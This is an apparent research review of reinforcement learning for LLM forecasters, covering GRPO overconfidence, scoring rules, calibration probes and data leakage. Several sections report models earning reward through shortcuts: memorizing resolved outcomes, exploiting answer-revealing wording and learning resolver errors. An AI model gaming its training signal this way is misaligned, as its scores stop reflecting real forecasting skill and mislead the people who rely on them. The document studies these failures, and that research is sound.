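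Chandak and colleagues tested the final model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets not used in training. It had a better Brier score than the far larger gpt-oss-120b and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate still. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. The test questions came from the same kind of pipeline as the training questions, so they too are mostly about events that happened and that journalists reported.

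In a separate experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 such questions to the final training set, and the finished model improved on this type of question, although a few larger models remained ahead.

### Why models memorize repeated events

Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once because further passes led it to learn the outcomes. On the first pass, the model has to forecast from the news in its prompt. The update then makes rollouts that leaned towards the correct answer more likely, especially for that question. When the question comes up again, the model already leans towards that answer, and the rollouts that lean furthest towards it get the highest rewards.

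A strictly proper scoring rule does not prevent this. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who answers 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and more skill cannot reduce it. But a model that remembers the outcome can answer 0 or 1 and get a perfect score of 0. Once a model forecasts reasonably well, remembering is by far the easiest way for it to earn more reward on a question it has seen before. Its training score then keeps improving while its forecasts on new questions stay the same or get worse.

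Training on the same questions a few times does not always visibly hurt a model. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, makes two passes through 1,024 prediction-market questions with 32 rollouts each. The table shows its results on later questions, converted to Brier scores. Always answering with the training set's base rate would score 0.229 on those questions.

| Model | Before training | After one pass | Halfway through the second pass | After two passes |
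|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.200 | 0.174 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.205 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Most of the improvement came in the first pass. Forecasts were slightly better by the end of the second pass, but scores varied so much between checks that the extra gain could be due to chance. The developers caution that Qwen's knowledge cutoff is unverified, so some of the answers may have been in its training data.

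Researchers who do make repeated passes can hold back a validation set, a group of questions the model never trains on, and keep the version that does best on it. This works only if training does not give away the answers to the held-back questions. Turtel and colleagues gave every test question a forecast date after the last training question had resolved. Mantic's test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions run to December of that year. The test questions were not in the training set, but the model had trained on outcomes from during and after the test period, which can contain hints about earlier events, as in the example of the election and the primaries. Mantic does not estimate how much this affected the score of 45.8.

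### Training agents to search for evidence

In all the projects described so far, developers chose the news before training began, so the model learned to weigh evidence but not to look for it. *FutureWorld* trains agents, models that can use tools such as web search, on live questions. Every evening the system gives an agent 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent makes four attempts at each question, searching the web at least once per attempt, and the system stores the attempts. The next evening the system looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and updates the agent's weights.

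Over five days of observation, the system discarded an average of 36% of questions because their outcomes were not available at the scheduled time. That left about 320 usable questions a day, or 2,600 over the eight days of training. The developers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and tested each day's version of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration all generally improved from day to day. The test covers a single day's questions, so it is weak evidence of general skill. It also cannot show whether the models became better at judging or at copying, because the agents could search prediction-market sites for the crowd's probability.

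AlphaBet also trains an agent to search, but on past questions. Ye and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, tools for searching, reading articles and running calculations. The agent could find only news published by the forecast date. For many questions it had to divide its probability among several answers, so Ye and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the answers. A 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5 on this version instead of 0.25, so the results are not comparable with the results above.

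On 230 events from March to May 2026, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers scores 0.771. The agent's top choice was correct on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6% before training. On FutureX, a benchmark of questions about upcoming events, the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Ye and colleagues also applied Chandak and colleagues' method to the same model. It helped on FutureX, but on the 230 events the resulting model scored 0.765, worse than the untrained model. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It apparently searched too little because it had trained on articles that someone else had selected.

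To test whether AlphaBet had learned to find better evidence or to use it better, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent retrieved before and after training. They then had several models forecast from each set without tools. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
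| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every forecaster did better with the articles the agent found after training, so the agent learned to search. But that improvement is only 0.011 to 0.016, while AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06 when both had the same articles. More than half of that 0.06 gap remains without any articles. A model without articles can use only general knowledge and its sense of how such questions usually turn out, so training probably taught the model better default probabilities to a large extent. Those defaults come from recent questions that resolved within weeks or months.

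### Several forecast dates for one event

In AlphaBet's training, the agent forecast most events on several dates. To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues also trained a version that saw each event on only one date, with the dates split evenly among early, middle and late. It scored 0.668 on the 230 events, compared with 0.626 for the version trained on several dates.

The benefit was larger for earlier forecasts. It was 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of resolution, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at seven to fourteen days and 0.072 beyond that. Training on early dates, when little evidence is available, seems to help most when the agent later has to forecast with similarly little evidence. Part of the difference may come from variety, because the single-date version had only about a quarter as many distinct tasks. Reusing outcomes could have encouraged memorization, but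 the version that reused them did better when both were tested on new events.

Ye and colleagues also tried letting the agent carry notes on its beliefs from one date to the next, but the score was slightly worse, at 0.630. Training rewards each date's forecast separately, so a note that becomes useful only later earns no credit when the agent writes it. A forecaster following a question for ten years would depend heavily on such notes.

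### How the trained models compare with the market

Market prices are a demanding benchmark because they combine the judgement of many people with money at stake. Turtel and colleagues found that the untrained model's Brier score was 0.064 worse than the market's and the trained model's was 0.039 worse, so training closed about 40% of the gap. The market also scored far better than o1. Ye and colleagues similarly found that the untrained model typically gave the actual outcome about half the probability that the crowd gave it, and AlphaBet about two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general-purpose model, did slightly better than AlphaBet but also trailed the crowd. Outcome training has mostly brought small or mid-sized models up to the level of larger models without it, and neither kind has matched the crowd in these tests.

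A model that forecasts less accurately than the market can still find questions the market has mispriced. To test this, Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and added one cent per share for fees. The ReMax model made $52 on $433 of bets, a return of about 12%, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it worked no better than chance.

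The untrained model also made a profit, even when the simulation forced it to bet on every question. A 14-billion-weight model given a few headlines should not beat an active market, so some of the prices were probably poor estimates. Turtel and colleagues excluded only questions with no trading at all. A price near 50% can mean that traders are evenly split or that hardly anyone has traded yet. In the second case, a real bettor could buy only a few shares before the price moved.

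## Hedging and overconfidence in trained forecasters

Hedging means reporting a probability closer to 50%, or to the base rate, than the evidence warrants. Overconfidence is the opposite error, reporting a probability more extreme than the evidence warrants. A forecaster who gives 30% to most questions may be hedging, or may have little evidence. A model with no news about the Russia–Ukraine ceasefire should report roughly the share of such questions that resolve yes. If it has articles that support 5% but reports 20%, it is hedging.

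Experiments on outcome training have so far found more overconfidence than hedging, even though a confident miss loses far more reward than a cautious one. The clearest cause of the overconfidence is a step in the standard GRPO algorithm, not the scoring rule.

### How to tell hedging from caution

The simplest test for hedging or overconfidence is to group forecasts by stated probability and count how often the events happened. If events forecast at 70% happen 85% of the time, and events forecast at 30% happen 15% of the time, the forecaster is hedging towards 50%. If events forecast at 70% happen only 55% of the time, it is overconfident. The expected calibration error cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures the size of the gap between forecast and observed frequency, not its direction.

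A calibration test misses hedging towards the base rate. Suppose half the questions in a set have a 10% chance of resolving yes and the other half a 50% chance, and the articles show which are which. A model that ignores the articles and always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the questions resolve yes. To detect this kind of hedging, researchers have to compare the model's forecasts with those that another forecaster or method makes from the same evidence.

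### When a reward favours caution

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9. The table gives the expected loss for three reported probabilities under the log score and the Brier score, with the log score's sign reversed so that lower is better for both.

| Report | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.441 | 0.130 |
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.100 |

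When the true probability is 0.9, the log score and the Brier score both favour reporting 0.9, but they rank a report of 0.7 and a near-certain report differently. The near-certain report is much worse than 0.7 under the log score but better under the Brier score, where the expected added penalty depends only on the distance from the true probability. For example, reports of 0.81 and 0.99 are both 0.09 away from 0.9, so each adds 0.008 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, 0.81 adds 0.031 and 0.99 adds 0.144, almost five times as much.

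This asymmetry matters for a model whose answers vary between rollouts. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the model's answers are equally likely to land 0.09 above or below a central value. The best central value is 0.9 under the Brier score but about 0.85 under the log score, because the model gains by keeping its highest answers away from 1. Uncertainty about the true probability does not have this effect. If the chance could equally well be 0.8 or 1, the best report is 0.9 under either rule. So the log score rewards a model for shading its forecasts only if its answers are noisy, and less so as they become more consistent.

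The safeguards that developers add to the log score can make it reward overconfidence instead of penalizing it when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. Ye and colleagues keep the reward finite by treating any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, and they show that the resulting score is no longer proper. If an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance, a forecaster scores slightly better on average by reporting zero than by reporting the true probability.

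Other parts of training can encourage caution. Lee and colleagues describe a rule that Halawi and colleagues used, which accepts forecasts up to 15 points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price is 60%, the rule accepts 60% to 75% when the event happens and 45% to 60% when it does not. Suppose the model has evidence that the true probability is 90%. If the accepted answers fall in the middle of each range, they average 66%, so a model that learns from them will hedge towards the market.

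Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, which preserves some of any hedging it did before training. Wrongly recorded outcomes reward caution too, because an event that was certain to happen is sometimes recorded as not having happened. Finally, developers often ask for caution directly. The prompt that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules includes an instruction to "widen uncertainty" when the articles are insufficient, while the AlphaBet prompt has warnings against both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging".

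### How dividing rewards by their spread causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division keeps updates about the same size on every question, but in forecasting it also removes information the model needs to become calibrated.

Suppose two rollouts end in 0.7 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.7. Under the Brier score, the 0.8 earns 0.05 more than the 0.7 if the event happens and 0.15 less if it does not. On average, it earns 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01 relative to the 0.7, so the score favours the honest forecast. With the division, the better rollout always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the original gap was. The 0.8 then gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, which averages +0.4, so training favours the exaggerated forecast.

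Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analysed this effect for yes/no outcomes. They showed that the division makes GRPO overestimate the advantage of overconfident predictions, and that the bias becomes more extreme once the model is already very overconfident. Without the division, the updates are approximately unbiased. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. If q(k) is the true probability of answer k, the division makes the model aim instead at

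target(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)].

Here σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts if k turns out to be the answer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum in the second part runs over all answers and makes the targets add up to 1. The formula gives extra weight to answers whose rewards differ little across rollouts.

For a yes/no question under the Brier score, suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.7. Near 0.7, a small change in the forecast changes the reward by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times as much if the event happens, and by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much if it does not. The two standard deviations are therefore in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4. Ignoring ε, the target for yes is

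(0.7 / 0.6) ÷ (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) ≈ 0.845.

Once the model reports 0.845, the same calculation gives a new target of 0.927, and then 0.967. If we define odds as the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. The target is therefore always higher than the current forecast if the true probability is above 50%, and always lower if it is below, so training keeps pushing the forecast towards 1 or 0. Switching to the log score gives the same target, because its standard deviations are in the same ratio.

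This calculation assumes many rollouts that all use the same evidence. Real groups can have as few as four rollouts, and agents may find different articles. Ye and colleagues also note that the formula gives only the direction of the push at a given moment. With several possible answers, the distortion can flatten a forecast or move probability from one answer to another.

In practice, the division has mostly made forecasts too extreme. In their 2025 work on prediction markets, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with President Macron that day, the model reasoned that the chance was extremely low and answered 0.000. The share of forecasts in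 those outer ranges was 13.1% for a later model trained on the larger question set, with penalties for unreadable answers. Some market questions do deserve a forecast close to 0 or 1, so these shares do not show whether 7.9% was too few.

Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same model with and without the division under two rewards. The table gives the Brier scores on the 230 test events, with errors summed over all the answers.

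| Training reward | Division by spread | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 on these events, so training with the division apparently made its forecasts worse. Part of the gap under the Brier reward arises because 121 of 3,188 answers were unusable with the division, compared with 3 without it. But the version trained with the division was still significantly worse when Ye and colleagues compared only questions where both versions gave valid forecasts. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often their top answer was correct. That fits the calculation above, in which the model still learns which answer is more likely but exaggerates how likely it is.

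Lee and colleagues warn that outcome training risks pushing forecasts towards 0% and 100%, citing the 2025 work of Turtel and colleagues. In that work, however, the extreme forecasts came mainly from the version with the division. Repeated passes through the same questions can also produce extreme forecasts, because the model memorizes outcomes. Neither problem is inherent in scoring forecasts against outcomes.

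### Five scoring rules under the same training

In 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters when training without the division or the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the reward, and tested each version on 965 other questions. All five rewards are strictly proper, so in theory they favour honest reports.

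Three scores were used besides the log and Brier scores: the spherical score, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. Beta scores weight errors differently across the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

The table also includes a bias–information–noise analysis, which fits a statistical model to estimate why one set of forecasts has a better Brier score than another. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that does not. The last three columns show how much the change in each contributed to the difference in score, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the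 change made the score worse.

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Change in bias | Change in information | Change in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |
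| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |

All five trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained model, and their calibration curves were generally closer to perfect. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so the untrained model's probabilities were probably too high. Training therefore moved forecasts away from 50%, the opposite of what the hedging theory predicts. Under four of the five rules, reducing bias contributed more to the estimated gain than getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Under Beta(8,8), the two contributed about equally. Much of what the models learned was therefore how high their probabilities should generally be for these questions.

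The log-trained model comes closest to what a cautious reward might produce. Its forecasts were less noisy than the Brier-trained model's, as the heavy log penalty on extreme wrong answers should encourage, but they also carried less information. Yet this model had the lowest calibration error, so it was not noticeably hedging towards 50%. It may have been making less use of its articles than it could, which a calibration test would not reveal.

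The Beta(8,8) scoring rule barely improved calibration, probably because it gives so little weight to low probabilities. It penalizes a forecast of 55% for an event with a 45% chance roughly 300 times as much as a forecast of 15% for an event with a 5% chance. Most events in the training set did not happen, so many of the forecasts that needed correcting were in the range where the reward hardly changes. Developers who want good forecasts of rare events would have to avoid rules like this one, even though it is strictly proper.

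The differences between the better rules are small, and the main comparison trained each model only once. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166, and the average AUC-ROC was identical, so the Brier-trained model's lead in ranking events disappeared. The log-trained models had a lower average ECE, 0.043 compared with 0.066, but one of the three did worse than the best Brier-trained model. The difference in information and noise persisted across seeds. The evaluation method also affects how the models rank. When Turtel and colleagues scored one answer per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model had the lowest ECE and, by a small margin, the lowest Brier score.

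### What a model's internal state reveals

If a model hedges, its stated probability should leave out some of what it has worked out from its evidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for this missing information in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. They used the open-ended questions from Chandak and colleagues, for which the model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

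A probe, a small classifier trained on the forecaster's internal activations as it produces an answer, estimated whether that answer would be correct. The forecaster's weights stayed fixed. On 3,020 answers, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the forecaster's stated probabilities. Nearly all the error in the stated probabilities was overconfidence. Answers that the forecaster gave a probability of about 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those it gave about 75% were correct 44% of the time. Its probabilities below 50% were nearly right.

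The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the stated probabilities did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.756 against 0.758. The stated probabilities therefore seemed to contain roughly the same information as the probe about which answers were more likely to be right, but on a scale that was too extreme. This result comes from one model, and a better probe might find information that this one missed.

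Sarfati and colleagues found more unstated knowledge in GLM-4.5-Air, which they used without any forecasting training. The probe's AUC-ROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe still scored higher after they removed answers whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability. On a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated, but its advantage in ranking was not significant after a similar check. One possible explanation is that outcome training teaches a model to put what it has worked out into its stated probability, but the comparison cannot establish this because the models differ in size and origin.

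Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether reasoning changes a model's confidence. They had a 32-billion-weight model from the same Eternis family answer without reasoning first. Its average confidence on each question closely tracked its confidence when it reasoned (a rank correlation of 0.90), and its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. If confidence is largely fixed before the model starts to reason, it may reflect a habitual response to the type of question more than a careful weighing of evidence.

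The written reasoning is also a poor guide to whether a forecast is hedged. In another test, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the 8-billion-weight model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this moved the forecast by more than five points, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

### Corrections after training

Recalibration can correct miscalibration without retraining the model. Developers collect the model's forecasts on resolved questions and fit a rule that converts each stated probability into the observed frequency. For Eternis-Forecaster, such a rule would turn 93% into about 70% and 75% into about 44%. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a curve that never decreases, so a higher stated probability always becomes an equal or higher corrected one. The correction can therefore fix the scale of the probabilities but cannot recover evidence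 that the model did not use. If a model gives 30% to every question, its corrected forecasts will also all be the same.

The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with maths problems, training probes on one collection and testing them on contests outside it. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, isotonic recalibration gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. For the untrained Qwen3-8B, the best recalibrated alternative had an ECE of 0.270, while the probe's was 0.083. Maths answers are not forecasts, but the results show that a recalibration rule can fail when the questions change.

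Averaging several answers reduces noise. In the comparison of scoring rules, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 for the untrained model and from 0.165 to 0.161 for the Brier-trained model. It did not improve calibration for the log-trained or Brier-trained model, whose ECEs rose by about 0.003.

An average of forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.4, which gives about 84.5%, but the average is still 70%. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by "extremizing", or pushing the average away from 50%. GRPO's division also gave 84.5% because it too squares the odds, which is correct only when there are two independent sources of evidence.

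Five answers from the same model with the same articles are much closer to one independent forecast than to five, so pushing their average toward 0 or 1 would mostly add overconfidence. This adjustment is easier to justify when the forecasters search for different evidence. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained with different scoring rules, since those models make different errors, but have not tested this.

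### Questions with other base rates

In the comparison of scoring rules, the training and test questions resolved yes at nearly the same rate, so a model that learned to start its forecasts from about 27% would look well calibrated. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on this base rate, which they did not vary.

Suppose a model learns to start from a base rate of 27% and adjusts correctly for the evidence in its articles. If it still starts from 27% on a new set of questions with a different base rate, we would have to correct its forecasts by replacing the old base-rate odds with the new ones.

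| Share of new questions that resolve yes | Correct forecast when the model gives 27% | Correct forecast when the model gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% |

The model greatly overestimates the probability of rare events on the questions with a 5% base rate, and its forecasts are too low throughout on those with a 60% base rate. If it has no useful evidence on the 60% questions and always answers 27%, its expected Brier score is 0.349, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Starting from 27% was justified caution on the original questions. A recalibration rule fitted to those questions would not help, because the forecasts were already calibrated there.

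The yes rate also depends on how people word questions. Most questions about news ask whether something will change, such as whether governments will sign a ceasefire or suspend a tariff, so no usually means things stay as they are. A model trained on them could learn that change is rare within a few weeks, or that the answer is usually no. Both lessons lead to similar forecasts on the training questions, but to opposite forecasts on a question such as whether NATO will still exist in 2040, where yes means nothing has changed.

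## Ambiguous resolution criteria, wrong answer keys and shortcuts

Training scores forecasts against recorded answers, which a resolver produces by applying the resolution criteria to later evidence. A strictly proper score therefore gives the highest expected reward for reporting the probability that the resolver will record yes. This usually matches the probability of the event, but the two can differ when the criteria are unclear or the resolver makes mistakes. Training data can also contain clues to the answer that have nothing to do with forecasting, and a model earns reward for using them.

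### Reading the criteria and predicting the resolver

One example question from Turtel and colleagues asks whether the India–Russia summit of December 2025 would confirm a new rupee–ruble payment mechanism that bypasses SWIFT, the international bank-messaging network. News articles before the summit predicted progress on payments, so a model that relied on the question's title might give a high probability. But the criteria require an official statement that the system is ready for use or already being deployed, so an agreement to keep discussing it would not count. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that a market's title does not decide how it resolves. The answer depends on details such as which sources count, when the deadline falls and how the rules treat unusual cases, some of which may be clarified only later. Reading such details closely is a real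 forecasting skill that would also help with a treaty or a contract.

Sometimes the criteria leave the answer open. Polymarket relies on UMA, a cryptocurrency protocol, for its rulings. A participant deposits money and proposes an outcome, which becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's tokens. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, which drew over $200 million in trading. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders ruled that it was not. A forecaster who knew what he would wear would still have had to predict the vote.

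Such rulings are fairly predictable. Wen and colleagues asked five language models with web search how 259 disputed markets should resolve. The best three agreed with UMA's final ruling in 88% to 90% of cases. The models were told to use only information from before the ruling, but searches can return later pages, so these figures may be too high.

Learning a resolver's errors is different from reading criteria well. Suppose a resolver records no whenever a quick search finds nothing, and so misses a quarter of the obscure regulatory decisions that did happen. If such a decision has a 40% chance, the resolver records yes 30% of the time. A model that reports 30% then gets an expected Brier score of 0.21, while one that reports the true 40% gets a worse score of 0.22. With a more careful resolver, the 30% forecast would lose its advantage, but reading the criteria closely would still improve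 scores.

### How often the recorded answer is wrong

Bosse and colleagues measured the errors of an automated resolver that used three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. An expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. One yes should have been no, one no should have been yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. If only the two flipped answers count, the same method gives about 2.9%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports an error rate below 5% for a simpler resolver based on the search service Perplexity. Paleka and colleagues cite that rate as 1% to 5%.

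Some of these errors follow a pattern that a model could learn. Current agents struggle with long PDF documents and with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load content. Gemini 3 Pro also tends to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source, and on its own it would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. More careful resolution takes an expert an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so checking the 7,076 training questions in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules would take about 1,500 hours.

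Prediction markets sometimes resolve questions wrongly, even with human resolvers and money at stake. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket question from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed resolving the question yes, and it resolved yes despite a challenge. About $7 million had been traded. Traders can also profit from a wrong ruling. Once the result is clear, shares in the losing outcome cost almost nothing, and anyone who buys them and then sways the resolution vote collects the full payout.

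A question's format can force a wrong answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports that the organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true in its market on the event.

Few proposed outcomes are disputed. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed outcomes, or 1.0%, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives about 1.5%. These rates do not measure how often answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of challenges concerned outcomes proposed before the specified resolution time, so many disputes stop a premature answer from becoming final. Other wrong answers may go unchallenged because nobody has enough money at stake to check them.

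### What wrong answers do to forecasts of rare events

Suppose the resolver flips a share e of all answers, regardless of the question. An event with true probability q then gets a recorded yes in two ways: it happens and the resolver is right, or it does not happen and the resolver is wrong. The best report is therefore

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q).

If an event has a 1% chance of happening and the resolver flips 3% of answers, the resolver records yes with probability 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0394, or 3.9%. About three quarters of that comes from the resolver's mistakes.

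| True probability | Best report, 1% flipped | Best report, 3% flipped | Best report, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 94.1% |

If a fraction e of the answers are flipped, forecasts near 50% barely change, but no forecast falls below about e. With 3% flipped, a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a forecast of 3.1%, which is 31 times too high, and a disaster ten times as likely gets only 3.9%. If a safety measure cut the risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the best-scoring forecast would fall only from 3.9% to 3.5%. A planner who judged the measure by the proportional drop in risk would conclude that it did little.

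The log score pushes forecasts towards this floor more strongly than the Brier score does. When 3% of answers are flipped, reporting the true probability of 1% instead of 3.9% worsens the expected log score by about 15% and the expected Brier score by about 2%. Paleka and colleagues assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and show that the log score then favours a forecaster who never goes below a floor t or above 1 − t over one who reports the true probabilities exactly. The best t is 2e/(1 + 2e), where e is the share of flipped answers, so it is 5.7% when 3% are flipped.

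Major disasters are easier to resolve than routine questions, because a war between great powers would be obvious. A model that learned this distinction would not need the floor for disasters. But training sets contain few disasters, so the model has to learn from routine questions how to treat very unlikely events. If 700 routine questions each have a true probability of 0.1%, fewer than one should resolve yes on average, but if 3% of the answers are flipped, about 21 will be labeled yes. Training on those labels could easily teach the model to give nearly impossible events a 3% chance.

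If developers knew e, they could undo the distortion by converting a report r into (r − e)/(1 − 2e). With e at 3%, this turns 3.94% back into 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in e when an event's probability is near 0 or 1, where it is most needed. If the true flip rate is 2% and the developers assume 3%, the best report for a 1% event is 2.96%, which the formula converts into a probability slightly below zero.

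### Wording that reveals the answer

Training questions can also give away their answers. Questions written from news reports are often so specific that the wording suggests the answer is yes, as with one in Dai and colleagues' dataset about a body in a Detroit trash can.

Paleka and colleagues tested for such clues with DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021. They trained it to answer the questions without news articles, and split the data by date so that it could not learn later outcomes. A model this weak should do little better than guessing. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions in Dai and colleagues' dataset right, on a balanced set where guessing would score 50%. It also got up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. When Paleka and colleagues recreated the dataset with a newer model and better prompts, accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%,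 still more than double the chance rate. Accuracy was 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

Outcome training on such a dataset would reward the model for treating specific detail as a sign that the answer is yes. But in a real question, each extra condition makes the event less likely. The deadlines of the early-resolving questions described above contain a similar clue.

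Clarifications of a question's rules may be a subtler source of clues to its answer. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators on Polymarket, most of them posted after the technical request for a resolution existed but before anyone had proposed an outcome. If a developer downloads a question after it has resolved and pairs the final text with an earlier forecast date, the model may read a rule written in response to later events. For instance, from a note on whether a dark jacket counts as a suit, the model could infer that someone had worn a dark jacket.

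### Search results from after the forecast date

When a model trains on past questions, its search tool should return only what was available on the forecast date. Many developers rely on search engines' date filters for this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collecting about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model graded the pages. In a sample of 134 pages, its grades matched human grades exactly 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

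They found four ways for later facts to get through:

- **Updated pages.** A missile-tracking database from 2017 came up for a question with a 2021 cutoff, but its owners had added launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article was free of later information, but a link beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
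- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 did not mention a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

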